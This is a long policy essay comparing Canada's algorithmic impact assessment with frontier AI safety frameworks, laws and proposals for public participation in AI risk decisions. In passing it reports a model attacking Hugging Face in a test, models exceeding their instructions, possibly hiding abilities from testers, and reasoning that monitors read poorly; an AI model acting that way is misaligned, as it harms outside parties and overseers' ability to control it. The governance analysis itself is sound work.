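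Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54%, so the companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting one another's practices.

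All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, another name for a risk threshold. The policies tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it will accept, but outsiders can't see or challenge that tolerance.

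They recommend measuring both how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. When the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, which the company has worked out in advance from its risk tolerance. For Astra, OpenAI published a danger level, Critical, and a measure of one safeguard. Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking requests in a set of prompts designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would stop some of the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI did not publish the refusal rate that a Critical model must reach, so a reader can tell that Astra is better protected than Sol but not whether it is protected well enough.

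Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their policies start from a fixed list of dangers. One remedy is open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a list of what to look for. Another is to learn from people who have already encountered a problem. AISI designed its supply-chain test after AI models had attacked real open-source projects. It called information from earlier incidents a valuable tool, but said that finding new kinds of failure remains unsolved.

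Many commitments also leave the company free to decide later. Policies say that a company "may consider" pausing development, and often do not make clear who could veto a release. Several policies measure risk relative to competitors, so the standard drops if every company becomes less careful. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The exact percentages call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective. They also took their benchmark from a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write. But the findings on risk tolerance and unknown risks apply to nearly every company, so a slightly different scoring method would probably not reverse them.

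### What laws and codes add

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and supplying their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the Code's Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, a company must define its own measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached.

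The Code's safety and security chapter suggests ways for companies to gather background information about a risk. These include literature reviews and expert panels, as well as lay interviews, surveys and community consultations, for instance to study effects on vulnerable groups. A company can comply without using any of the participatory methods. The Code is stricter about experts. Companies that sign must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, for example if they search for suitable evaluators and find none. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and must not retaliate against workers who pass on safety concerns.

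California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they use third parties to assess that risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law covers a company's internal use of its models as well as public releases, and that a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. They add that it is unclear what would count as a violation. For example, it would be hard to fine a company for not pausing if it had promised only to "consider" a pause.

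The only formal role SB 53 gives the public is to report critical safety incidents, through a system that California's Office of Emergency Services must set up for them and for developers. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk. The public cannot request copies of the reports, but from 2027 the office is to publish an anonymised yearly summary. The law also protects employees who work on safety and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

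The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act give regulators, evaluators and employees defined ways to raise concerns. None requires a developer to consult the public or affected communities before a release, or to answer objections to a threshold.

### The two approaches compared

Set beside Canada's AIA, the frontier rules are more demanding about testing and less interested in who bears the harm.

| | Canada's AIA | Frontier safety rules |
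|---|---|---|
| **Object assessed** | One system that makes or supports an administrative decision | A model's abilities, whatever people later use it for |
| **Timing** | Start of design, again before production, then on a schedule | During development and before release; some testing afterwards |
| **Assessor** | The department that wants the system, with a peer reviewer of its choice from Level II | The developer, with outside testers that it admits |
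| **Whose evidence counts** | Officials and peer reviewers; clients and communities if the department consults them | Technical specialists inside and outside the company, including government testers |
| **Publication** | Completed form, plus a review or summary from Level II, before production | Framework and a summary of test results at release; fuller outside results sometimes weeks later |
| **Appeal** | Clients can contest a decision about their own case | Customers can seek wider access; the public can report incidents in California |

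Neither approach gives outsiders a way to appeal the decision to use or release the system itself. In Canada, a person who loses a benefit at least has a decision to contest, whereas someone whose electricity fails in a cyberattack may never find out that a particular model was involved.

### Swapping the tools

Canada's AIA would not apply to Astra as a product, because selling access to a model is not an administrative decision. A department that used Astra to help decide benefit claims would have to assess that use, but the questions would concern its claimants, not a stranger who uses the same model to attack the department's computers.

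If officials filled in the form for Astra anyway, they would not know who the clients were, how long the effects would last or whether anyone could reverse them. The rule for unknown answers is to choose the option with the lowest score. If that option scored zero on every question in the decision and impact areas, Astra would lose 60 of the 169 possible points. Even with the maximum risk score everywhere else, it would get 109 points, or about 64%. That would place it in Level III, below Level IV, the only level that requires approval from cabinet ministers. A model with vast but unknown possible harms could therefore face lighter duties than a system whose harms officials understood well.

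Unlike OpenAI's thresholds, the form includes questions about who would be hurt worst, whether anyone consulted them, and whether the damage would last. A developer could usefully answer them for each of its disaster scenarios, even if it had to guess.

A capability threshold would work even less well for the Employment Insurance model described earlier. Evaluators would find that the model can't hack anything or help anyone make a weapon, and would clear it. Suppose it then wrongly closed 1% of 100,000 files. A thousand people would go short of money, some unable to pay the rent, and the harm would still be far below what OpenAI counts as "severe".

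The threshold is also a poor guide to harm from a benefits model, because frontier rules become stricter as a model becomes more capable, while a benefits model does more harm when it is less capable and makes more mistakes. An average score would not show whether those mistakes fall mainly on, say, seasonal workers. To find out, someone has to compare error rates between groups, and claimants' associations could probably help identify which groups to compare.

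AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a non-profit, has proposed adding frontier safety practices to the Directive. In its response to the government's consultation, summarised in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the group asked for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight, scenario planning and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The group wanted safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation, because advanced AI in federal institutions could cause very serious harm.

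Unlike the questionnaire, a safety case would require a department to state a claim, such as that the model leaves fewer than one claimant in a thousand underpaid, and defend it with test results and an account of what happens when the model is wrong. A reviewer could challenge a weak step in that argument more easily than a points total. A safety case for the Employment Insurance model would have made it obvious at once that the error rate for underpaid claimants was missing. The government's stated aims for its June 2025 amendments included better testing and monitoring but not safety cases. Even with safety cases, officials would have had to decide whether one underpaid claimant in a thousand was acceptable, and AIGS Canada's summary does not propose giving claimants a say in that decision.

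## The case for giving affected communities a formal role

People who could be hurt by a benefits model or a hacking model have no guaranteed part in the decision to use it. Whether people at risk should have one is an old question in environmental policy. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, complained that analysts kept refining their models of acceptable risk and testing ways to inform the public, but did almost no research on how the public could inform officials.

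The next year, Fiorino compared five ways for the public to influence decisions about environmental risk, including public hearings, surveys and citizens' review panels. He gave three reasons for public participation, and the US National Academies later used them to defend public deliberation about risk. The normative reason is that leaving these decisions to technical experts is incompatible with democratic ideals. The substantive reason is that lay people's judgements about risk can be as sound as experts'. The instrumental reason is that decisions are more legitimate, and turn out better, when the public takes part.

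Companies are most likely to care about the argument from legitimacy. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, calls public anxiety about AI a commercial risk for developers and argues that people may accept a technology's trade-offs if they helped to shape it. But if a company could win acceptance more cheaply, for example by advertising, this argument would give it no reason to consult anyone. The case for a formal role needs arguments that hold even when the role is inconvenient for the developer.

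### Risks that other people impose

The moral argument has two premises. The first is that anyone who exposes others to a serious risk they have not accepted and cannot easily avoid owes them a say in whether and how to take that risk. The second is that developers of frontier models expose strangers to such risks. If both are true, developers owe those strangers a say. The Hugging Face breach makes the second premise hard to dispute, at least for hacking, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. AISIG, an AI safety group, similarly argues in *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political* that companies and states hold the power to decide while society at large bears the risks.

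The first premise need not require consulting people before every risky act. Drivers expose pedestrians to serious risk without asking them before each journey, but pedestrians have a say through the legislatures they elect, which set speed limits and driving tests. The argument is therefore strongest where no elected body has limited the risk. California's SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, and people outside California could not vote for the legislature that passed it.

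In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp apply a similar argument to the study of existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of some comparably permanent loss. They were criticising their own field, as they worked at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study such threats. They argue that the field's most influential approach relies on moral views that few people share, including the view that humanity must reach the highest feasible level of technology. On that approach's original definition, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology counts as an existential catastrophe. They conclude that "choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour".

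One objection is that democratic control would deprive research of support when it concerns dangers few people have heard of, as extinction from AI once was. That is a good reason to let scholars choose their own questions, since a scholar's odd definition exposes nobody to harm. A developer's definitions affect people more directly. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" helps determine which dangers the company must guard against, and the loss of a town's water supply for a week would probably not meet it.

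The moral argument does not determine how much say people should have, since a comment period and a veto would both give them some.

### What the sheep farmers knew

The argument from knowledge is that affected people know things that specialists miss, so decisions made without this knowledge will be worse. The classic case is from Cumbria, in north-west England, where thunderstorms in May 1986 washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident out of the air. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne interviewed hill farmers about the advice they received. Scientists first said that the fallout would have no effect, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely.

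The forecast of three weeks came from research on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. Cumbria's hills have acid, peaty soil, where the caesium stayed mobile and kept passing from the soil into the grass and then into the lambs. Scientists worked this out over the next two years as they looked for the reason contamination stayed high.

The farmers knew about sheep and land. To test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would protect the animals, scientists fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hillsides would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. They also advised farmers to keep their lambs until contamination fell, although the valleys did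 not have enough grass to feed them. Some farmers who followed the advice missed the deadline for compensation.

The farmers could help officials manage the hazard better, but measuring it took instruments and dose calculations. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that the restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep across the UK, and that the last of them ended only in 2012. Relations improved when farmers helped to take the measurements and discussed the results with the monitoring teams. But the restrictions ended after the Food Standards Agency recalculated the risk to people who ate the lamb. It estimated that the most exposed consumers received an average dose of less than 0.09 millisieverts a year, compared with a usual reference level of 1.

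Some readers have doubted that such research shows much local expertise. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book that seemed to take Wynne's study as its model, found that the book mostly showed local people struggling with the science and distrusting experts. Wynne attributes the distrust to the farmers judging the institutions as well as the information. They had heard confident statements that turned out to be wrong, and nobody had admitted the mistake.

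Nobody has long experience with a model capability that appeared last month, but capability is only part of the risk. Cremer and Kemp mention dividing global risks into hazards (what does the harm), vulnerabilities (why it would hurt people) and exposure (why people are in its way). Capability tests measure the hazard, but the people who would be harmed often know more about the vulnerabilities and exposure. A hospital's night staff know which tasks they can do on paper when the computers fail, and for how long. Volunteers who maintain free software know how closely they check a stranger's contribution when they are tired, which matters if a model can use fake identities to win their trust.

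The knowledge argument gets weaker as scenarios move further from anything people have lived through. Night staff can't say much about whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. The argument therefore supports a role in planning for disasters and choosing safeguards much more than a role in judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. This distinction may help clarify the precise role of community advocacy groups, a question left open by a Stanford workshop on AI safety. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, reports that much work in the field leaves these groups out, although they may have significant knowledge. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* gives a related reason to include outsiders: even well-run model evaluations cannot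 prevent harm on their own, and the expertise needed to prevent it often lies outside the companies.

Cremer and Kemp claim that democratic groups judge better than experts, even about the distant future. In the reprinted version of *Democratising Risk*, they cite work by Hong and Page, whose model shows a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforming a less diverse group of individually better ones. But the model assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer when someone finds it. People can't do this with forecasts of a disaster that has never happened, so the result may not carry over.

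Affected people could also help decide how much evidence to require before anyone acts. According to ScienceBlog's *Science Lags Behind Breakneck Tech Development*, Amy Orben of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell argue that digital products change too fast for scientists to test their harms in time. They propose adjusting how much evidence researchers and officials need before they start testing remedies. Panels of affected communities, members of the public or experts could set that level, according to *Harmful effects of digital tech* from St John's College, Cambridge. This takes no special technical skill, because the question is whether a false alarm would be worse than a late response.

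### Judging a risk one profits from

The remaining argument is about bias. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes judgement, and even honest people tend to favour the answer that pays them. A developer earns money from a release while strangers bear much of the risk, so the developer should not be the only judge.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Such an approach studies the risks of AI as part of the wider social systems in which people use it (Lazar, *Advocating for Sociotechnical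 AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*). Lazar and Nelson also warned that companies and others use unchecked digital technology "to pursue power and profit" at the expense of human rights and democracy (quoted in Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*).

Albergotti also reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky says that extinction and unfair bank loans are different problems and need different names, and he suspects that some people want a broader definition of safety in order to weaken work on extinction. Nelson replies that safety work at universities and technology companies was always broad, and that the narrower meaning came later. Yudkowsky may well be right that the two problems need different teams, but a company that separated them could still have to answer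 to people outside the company about both.

The argument from bias supports sharing the judgement with somebody other than the developer, but that could be a regulator or an independent auditor. OpenAI's cautious rating of Astra also suggests that financial interest does not always determine a developer's judgement. To justify a role for affected communities in particular, advocates must also show that independent experts are likely to share the developer's blind spots. There is some evidence for this. Cremer and Kemp describe a small research field that depends heavily on a few wealthy donors. By December 2021, one of them, Open Philanthropy, had made grants worth $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. That money did not come from selling models, so the problem is more a shared outlook than a shared financial interest.

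Outsiders also remember an institution's past conduct longer than insiders do. The Cumbrian farmers lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor fire in 1957 spread radioactive material over much the same hills. The authorities kept many details of the fire secret. In 1990 a television programme revealed that faults had caused the reactor to release radioactive material before the fire. When scientists said that the caesium on the hills came from Chernobyl, some farmers wondered whether it came from Sellafield. Even if a community's suspicions prove wrong, they can be a reason to let it check the facts.

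### A council that chooses model constitutions

Fiorino found that supporters of public deliberation in his day had a vision but no institutions to carry it out. Two proposals from 2026 are more concrete.

A model constitution is a document that sets out the values and rules a developer trains its model to follow. Anthropic wrote one for its model, Claude, without formal democratic oversight. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks a small number of private actors should not set these values and rules alone. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), he proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country. Members would serve two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. Experts in government and industry would compile the briefing material, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that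 evaluates AI models, would probably vet it.

The council would select three constitutions but not draft them. Frontier developers, a few research organisations, and members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 electronic signatures could submit candidates. CAISI would check the submissions for missing parts and undue risks, and evaluate how models trained under each one perform. The three constitutions would stay in force for two years. If new capabilities made one inadequate before then, CAISI could recall the council and suggest amendments. Later councils could keep, amend or replace them.

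The council's power would come from government purchasing. A developer would have to train its model under one of the three constitutions to win the federal contracts that the standard covers. Frazier expects few developers to refuse and give up those contracts, and he thinks that large firms and non-profits would also prefer models that meet the standard. This arrangement ranks well above consultation on Arnstein's ladder because the council's members would make a choice that takes effect.

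Their choice would still depend on the options others gave them. Developers would write some of the candidates, and industry experts would help write the briefing. A tenants' association or a group of software volunteers would struggle to collect 100,000 signatures. The council could end up choosing among three versions of what the industry already does, like the mothers in Arnstein's account who only knew to ask for playgrounds. It would help to let the first council amend the candidates, as later councils could.

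Small communities could also miss out. In a purely random draw for 100 seats, a group that makes up 1% of the population would get one seat on average, but more than a third of the time it would get none.

The council would have no say over a developer's capability thresholds or whether it releases a model. A constitution can tell a model not to attack outsiders, but AISI's tests of Astra showed that a model may go beyond its instructions anyway. Frazier is more optimistic, and points to Anthropic's recent models as arguably its best aligned so far. Rose supports the council but would leave matters such as national security to experts, which might put the most dangerous hacking abilities outside the council's remit. Frazier himself warns that the details may contain fatal flaws.

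### A ledger that ties input to changes

In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), Rashid Mushkani, a researcher in Montreal, starts from the problem that organisations often collect people's views, but afterwards nobody can tell what difference they made. Mushkani proposes a "participation ledger", a structured record that links each contribution to a change in an AI system and to a test of that change.

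One of his examples concerns a tool that generates pictures of proposed public spaces. A participant points out that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger records this comment, along with the participant's consent and terms of payment. The tool's maintainers fix the problem and record the fix. They also write a test, with a set of prompts and a way to score the pictures, and run it on every new version. If a later version fails, a community steward can issue a "capability voucher" that pauses that function until the maintainers have repaired it. Contributors can earn credits when their test catches a fault, and the organisation can convert the credits into pay.

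Mushkani searched the documents of four urban AI projects and found that only one specified how it compensated participants, and none fully documented which contributions had led to which changes. The contributions may still have had an effect, but an outsider could not check this.

Mushkani's ledger has no council, and its participants are residents, workshop members, people who report harms, and stewards whom the adopting organisation authorises to act for a community. The stewards have power only within that organisation. A city could let them pause its own use of a model, for example, but they could not stop the developer from selling the model to others. Mushkani has checked that the record format works but has not yet tried the ledger in a working public service.

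He acknowledges that an organisation could use the ledger to track its critics, and that people might submit poor contributions to earn credits. A record good enough to audit may compromise the privacy of people who later want to withdraw. Officials could also fill in every field without giving up any power. The ledger records which changes maintainers attribute to a comment, but the comment may not be the real reason for them.

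The design would suit Canada's Employment Insurance model well. If a claimants' association reported that the model was wrongly closing seasonal workers' files, the department could turn the complaint into a test of the error rate for those workers and repeat it at every update. With a frontier model, software volunteers could describe how a stranger might win their trust, and the developer could turn that description into a test. But a published test may end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI suspected happened with its public hacking benchmark, so the developer or an outside evaluator would have to keep the details private, and the volunteers would have to trust them to run it properly.

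### Being heard, getting reasons and refusing

A formal role could give affected communities one or more of three rights. A right to be heard requires the decision-maker to ask for their views while the decision can still change, and to consider them. A right to reasons requires it to answer their main objections in public. Only a right to refuse lets them stop the decision, though some people will see any formal role as a veto for fearful people.

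The knowledge argument supports only a right to be heard, since information is useful no matter who makes the decision. The argument from bias supports a right to be given reasons, because a self-interested judgement is easier to spot when the decision-maker has to explain it. Under such a right, OpenAI might have had to say what refusal rate it considered good enough for Astra, or why it accepted a model whose reasoning its monitors could read less well. It could have given any details that would help attackers to a regulator instead of the public.

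For a risk that many people share, the moral argument supports giving each affected group a part in a joint decision, but not a veto. Doctors need a patient's consent before they operate, which seems to support a right to refuse, but a patient who refuses decides mainly for herself. A group that blocks a model decides for everyone, including a hospital that wants the model to find its security flaws before criminals do. The hospital could object that the group had imposed a risk on it too. Neither of the 2026 designs includes a veto over release.

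Affected people can also be less fearful than their government. In Cumbria the government kept the restrictions for 26 years while farmers kept asking how long they would last. The farmers had a financial interest in selling their lambs, and the people who would eat the lamb were a different affected community with different interests. Cremer and Kemp worry more about frightened experts and governments. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of making everyone wear cameras and microphones to prevent catastrophic misuse of technology, and argue that democratic control would help to block such extreme measures.

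The opposite complaint, that a right to be heard and a right to reasons are too weak, may be a bigger problem for advocates. Arnstein would probably have called these rights tokenism, and organisations can ignore what they hear. A power to delay, which the Philadelphia residents in Arnstein's account had, would be stronger than either right but weaker than a veto. For a frontier model, the rule might require the developer to take objections for 30 days and answer the main ones before release. OpenAI gave 27 days' notice of Astra, so this rule would have added three days, plus the time needed to write the answers.

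## The case for leaving frontier risk to expert evaluators

People who think public pressure already makes risk regulation worse would worry about giving the public power to delay releases. The future US Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer made the best-known argument of this kind in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), a book about toxic waste and other hazards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later made a related argument. Neither was writing about AI, but the rules for frontier models follow much the same logic. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, normally requires outside evaluators but leaves community consultation optional.

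### Breyer's vicious circle

Breyer collected cases in which regulators spent heavily on small dangers. At a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, a last round of cleaning cost an extra $9.3 million. It raised the number of days a year that a child could safely eat the soil from 70 to 245 (Zubler, 1994), but the site was a swamp where children were unlikely to eat any.

Breyer called this tunnel vision. He also found that agencies put very different values on a life. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion per life. Some rules did more harm than good. Sewage regulations meant to save one life every five years would have encouraged the burning of waste and caused two extra cancer deaths every year.

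Breyer blamed a circle that starts when the public misjudges which risks are large. In 1990, advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the public worried about industrial pollution of waterways and hardly at all about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The agency's experts ranked them the other way round. Congress then responds to the public's worries with strict laws. Scientists cannot say exactly how dangerous a substance is, so the agency's decisions look arbitrary, the public trusts it less, and Congress steps in again. He did not expect education to help, since he thought ordinary people would always struggle with what he called "this inhuman type of problem".

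Breyer proposed that a small, prestigious group of career civil servants, with experience in several agencies and protection from political pressure, set priorities across the whole government. He thought this would help democratic control, because Congress and the public could follow a few policy choices with published criteria more easily than many scattered decisions.

Senator Joseph Biden called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist" at his confirmation hearings. Zubler accepted the economic diagnosis but thought Breyer underestimated ordinary people. Workers, for instance, judge the dangers of their jobs fairly accurately, and people who take medicines differ in how much risk they accept. He would keep direct regulation for cases where the information is too complex for most people or the people at risk are too scattered to bargain with those endangering them. Frontier AI fits both descriptions.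 Pollak (1995), in *Regulating Risks*, was more sceptical and questioned quantitative risk assessment, the supposedly scientific part of the process.

Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that social influence and peer pressure inflate some fears, and that precautions create new dangers. He wants regulators to weigh costs and benefits carefully, but he keeps a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. A model that could help someone shut down a power grid may well fall under this principle. Sunstein's argument could therefore support strict limits on frontier AI, although specialists would presumably decide which models the limits cover.

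Public opinion on AI only partly matches Breyer's account. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 57.5% of experts. But the public also expected slower progress. Asked when a model would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median member of the public said 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. People who expect slow progress seem as likely to ask for safeguards too late as too early.

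### What specialists contribute

Some writers on AI want to leave the hardest questions to specialists, as Rose does with national security. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, suggests that even a career in AI may not be enough preparation. Many respondents were "highly skilled in machine learning" but had "limited exposure to core AI safety concepts", and those who knew least about safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If professional researchers lack this background, members of the public presumably know even less. The survey cannot show that knowledge caused the concern, though, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

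Research on biological risk gives a better idea of what specialists add. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The researchers, working with SecureBio, then found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched such a team, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

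A public consultation could not test a model's knowledge of virology, because that takes virologists to write the questions and technical staff to run the model on them. This is the best reason to put expert evaluators in charge of measurement, and few supporters of public participation would dispute it.

### Experience of an untested capability

Nobody has lived through an attack by a model with abilities that no earlier model had, so neither affected people nor specialists have experience of one.

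In mid-2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether access to language models improves people's practical skills in a biology laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* compares predictions of the trial with its results. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. Once the forecasters had seen the results and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together.

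The trial brought people closer to agreement than their credentials had. This strongly supports testing, but it gives weaker support for trusting specialists' judgement about untested abilities. Ordinary people are not superforecasters, but lay panels have considered hazardous technologies that their members had never encountered.

### Keeping test details from attackers

Evaluators have good reason to keep some of their findings secret. A full report of how Astra broke into a browser would show others how to repeat the attack, and publishing test questions can make the test less reliable for later models. Supporters of leaving these judgments to experts argue that the public cannot usefully judge a release without seeing the evidence.

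Criminal courts also ask lay people to judge cases that involve secret evidence. Under the US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can allow prosecutors to replace a secret document with a summary, provided that the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. The jurors need no security clearance, and the judge reads the original to check that the summary is fair. When OpenAI summarised its internal report on Astra's safeguards, no outside official had to approve the summary. A lay panel on frontier AI would need someone independent to check such summaries against the originals.

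Another possibility is to give a few lay members security clearance. Canada already does something similar. It requires peer reviewers of government algorithms to be eligible for clearance and lets departments choose them from unions and advocacy groups. A cleared member could ask to see the evidence behind a claim, but she could not tell the people she represents what she had seen, so they would struggle to judge how well she had represented them. Clearance would also exclude some people, perhaps including those with the most reason to distrust the authorities.

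Publishing summaries takes the fewest resources, but AISI's tests of Astra show that a developer's summary can leave out an unflattering comparison. AISI could have avoided this by publishing its own summary, without the attack methods, on the day of release.

Much of what a lay panel would need is already public. OpenAI, for example, published the share of trick requests that Astra refused, and Apollo's warning that its tests were weak evidence. The dangerous details are mostly about how an attack works, and a panel doesn't need them to discuss how much protection people should have.

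### Consultations and release dates

The argument that public consultation is too slow is harder to answer. The European Commission normally keeps its public consultations open for 12 weeks, and Canada took comments on its AI register from January to March. If OpenAI had opened a 12-week consultation when it published its warning about Astra on 7 August, the consultation would have closed on 30 October, eight weeks after the release. A consultation opened on the day of release would have closed on 26 November. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks later, so the last comments would have been about a model it had already replaced.

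Delay also harms people. The 81 serious flaws that OpenAI's researchers found in Firefox using a model already existed, and each extra week would have given criminals more time to find them first. A company that consults for 12 weeks may also lose customers to one that does not, unless the law requires both to consult.

But fast release schedules affect experts too. Apollo had only three days with a near-final version of Astra. A schedule that is too fast for the public may also be too fast for evaluators, in which case the remedy would be to slow it down. OpenAI showed this is possible when it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

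A standing panel would avoid most of the delay. Frazier's council would spend three months learning about AI, but only once in a two-year term, and after that an organiser could probably convene it within days. It could read a summary of the test results while the developer finished its review. Its members might come to think like the experts who brief them, which is a reason to replace them regularly.

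The other way to save time is to consult on the limits before any model reaches them. OpenAI published its definition of Critical hacking ability in 2025, the year before it applied it to Astra. A consultation of normal length on the definition and the safeguards to go with it would have caused no delay. This approach seems better for most purposes because the same limit applies to many models.

But somebody has to foresee which limits will be needed. In the biosecurity study, experts and superforecasters expected models to reach certain dangerous abilities only around 2030, but models reached some of them within months. A consultation timed to such forecasts would have started years late. Governments or developers would do better to consult on dangerous capabilities while they still seem remote, and to consult again after an unexpected test result.

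### Who turns up

Only people with the time and money to reply take part in an open consultation. Breyer worried that interest groups benefit from scientific uncertainty, since a group can always claim with some plausibility that the rules rest on unreliable assumptions. In a consultation on frontier AI, large companies could assign lawyers to write long submissions, while a volunteer who maintains free software would have to write one in their spare time. Officials who counted the replies could easily mistake the industry's view for the public's.

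Random selection prevents anyone from gaining a panel seat by hiring more staff, but interest groups can still try to influence the briefing material. They can also try to influence closed procedures, where outsiders find it harder to notice. OpenAI's list of its advisers on dangerous capabilities already includes industry bodies.

Breyer's remedy fits current arrangements badly. He wanted officials whom politicians could not easily pressure and who had no product to sell. Most frontier evaluators work for the developer or test its models at its invitation, and the developer makes the decision. His argument better supports a public body like AISI, with power to demand access and delay a release, than leaving the matter to companies and the experts they choose.

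### What death counts leave out

The psychologist Paul Slovic found that experts and the public can rank risks differently because they use different criteria, whereas Breyer and Sunstein assume that the public has usually made a mistake. Experts' ratings tend to follow the number of deaths they expect from a hazard. Lay people can estimate deaths too, but their ratings also reflect whether the hazard inspires dread, whether people choose to face it, whether it could kill many at once, and how well anyone understands it. A person who fears a reactor accident more than a car journey may know that cars kill more people.

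The people exposed to frontier risks did not choose them, the worst cases would hurt thousands at once, and even specialists understand them poorly. A regulator who compared only expected deaths would leave out considerations that many people think important. Dread of such risks can also mislead people, so it makes sense to ask them for reasons as well as ratings.

In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), the legal scholar Dan Kahan called Sunstein's account the "irrational weigher" model, in which people try to weigh risks and do it badly. Kahan and his co-authors proposed cultural cognition instead, the idea that people judge a danger partly by whether it fits their view of how society should work. Someone who admires private enterprise, for example, may be slow to believe that a factory is poisoning a river. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic add that such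 worldviews also shape experts' judgements, and conclude that a commitment to democracy "forbids simply dismissing" popular perceptions as errors of reasoning.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, accept that the strongest case for Sunstein's programme, which they oppose, might be that it keeps the peace. If disputes about risk are really disputes about how to live, an open debate may turn into a fight over whose way of life the law endorses. Cost-benefit analysis can keep the peace because it is dull and technical. They say that anyone who prefers democratic methods has the difficult job of designing procedures that are rational and respect different worldviews. The technical language of capability levels could similarly calm arguments about AI, but it would do so by hiding the disagreement about values, and someone who lost out might reasonably object to that.

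### How experts' forecasts have fared

The case for experts also depends on how well they judge. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated long-term dangers and were offered money for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 9% chance.

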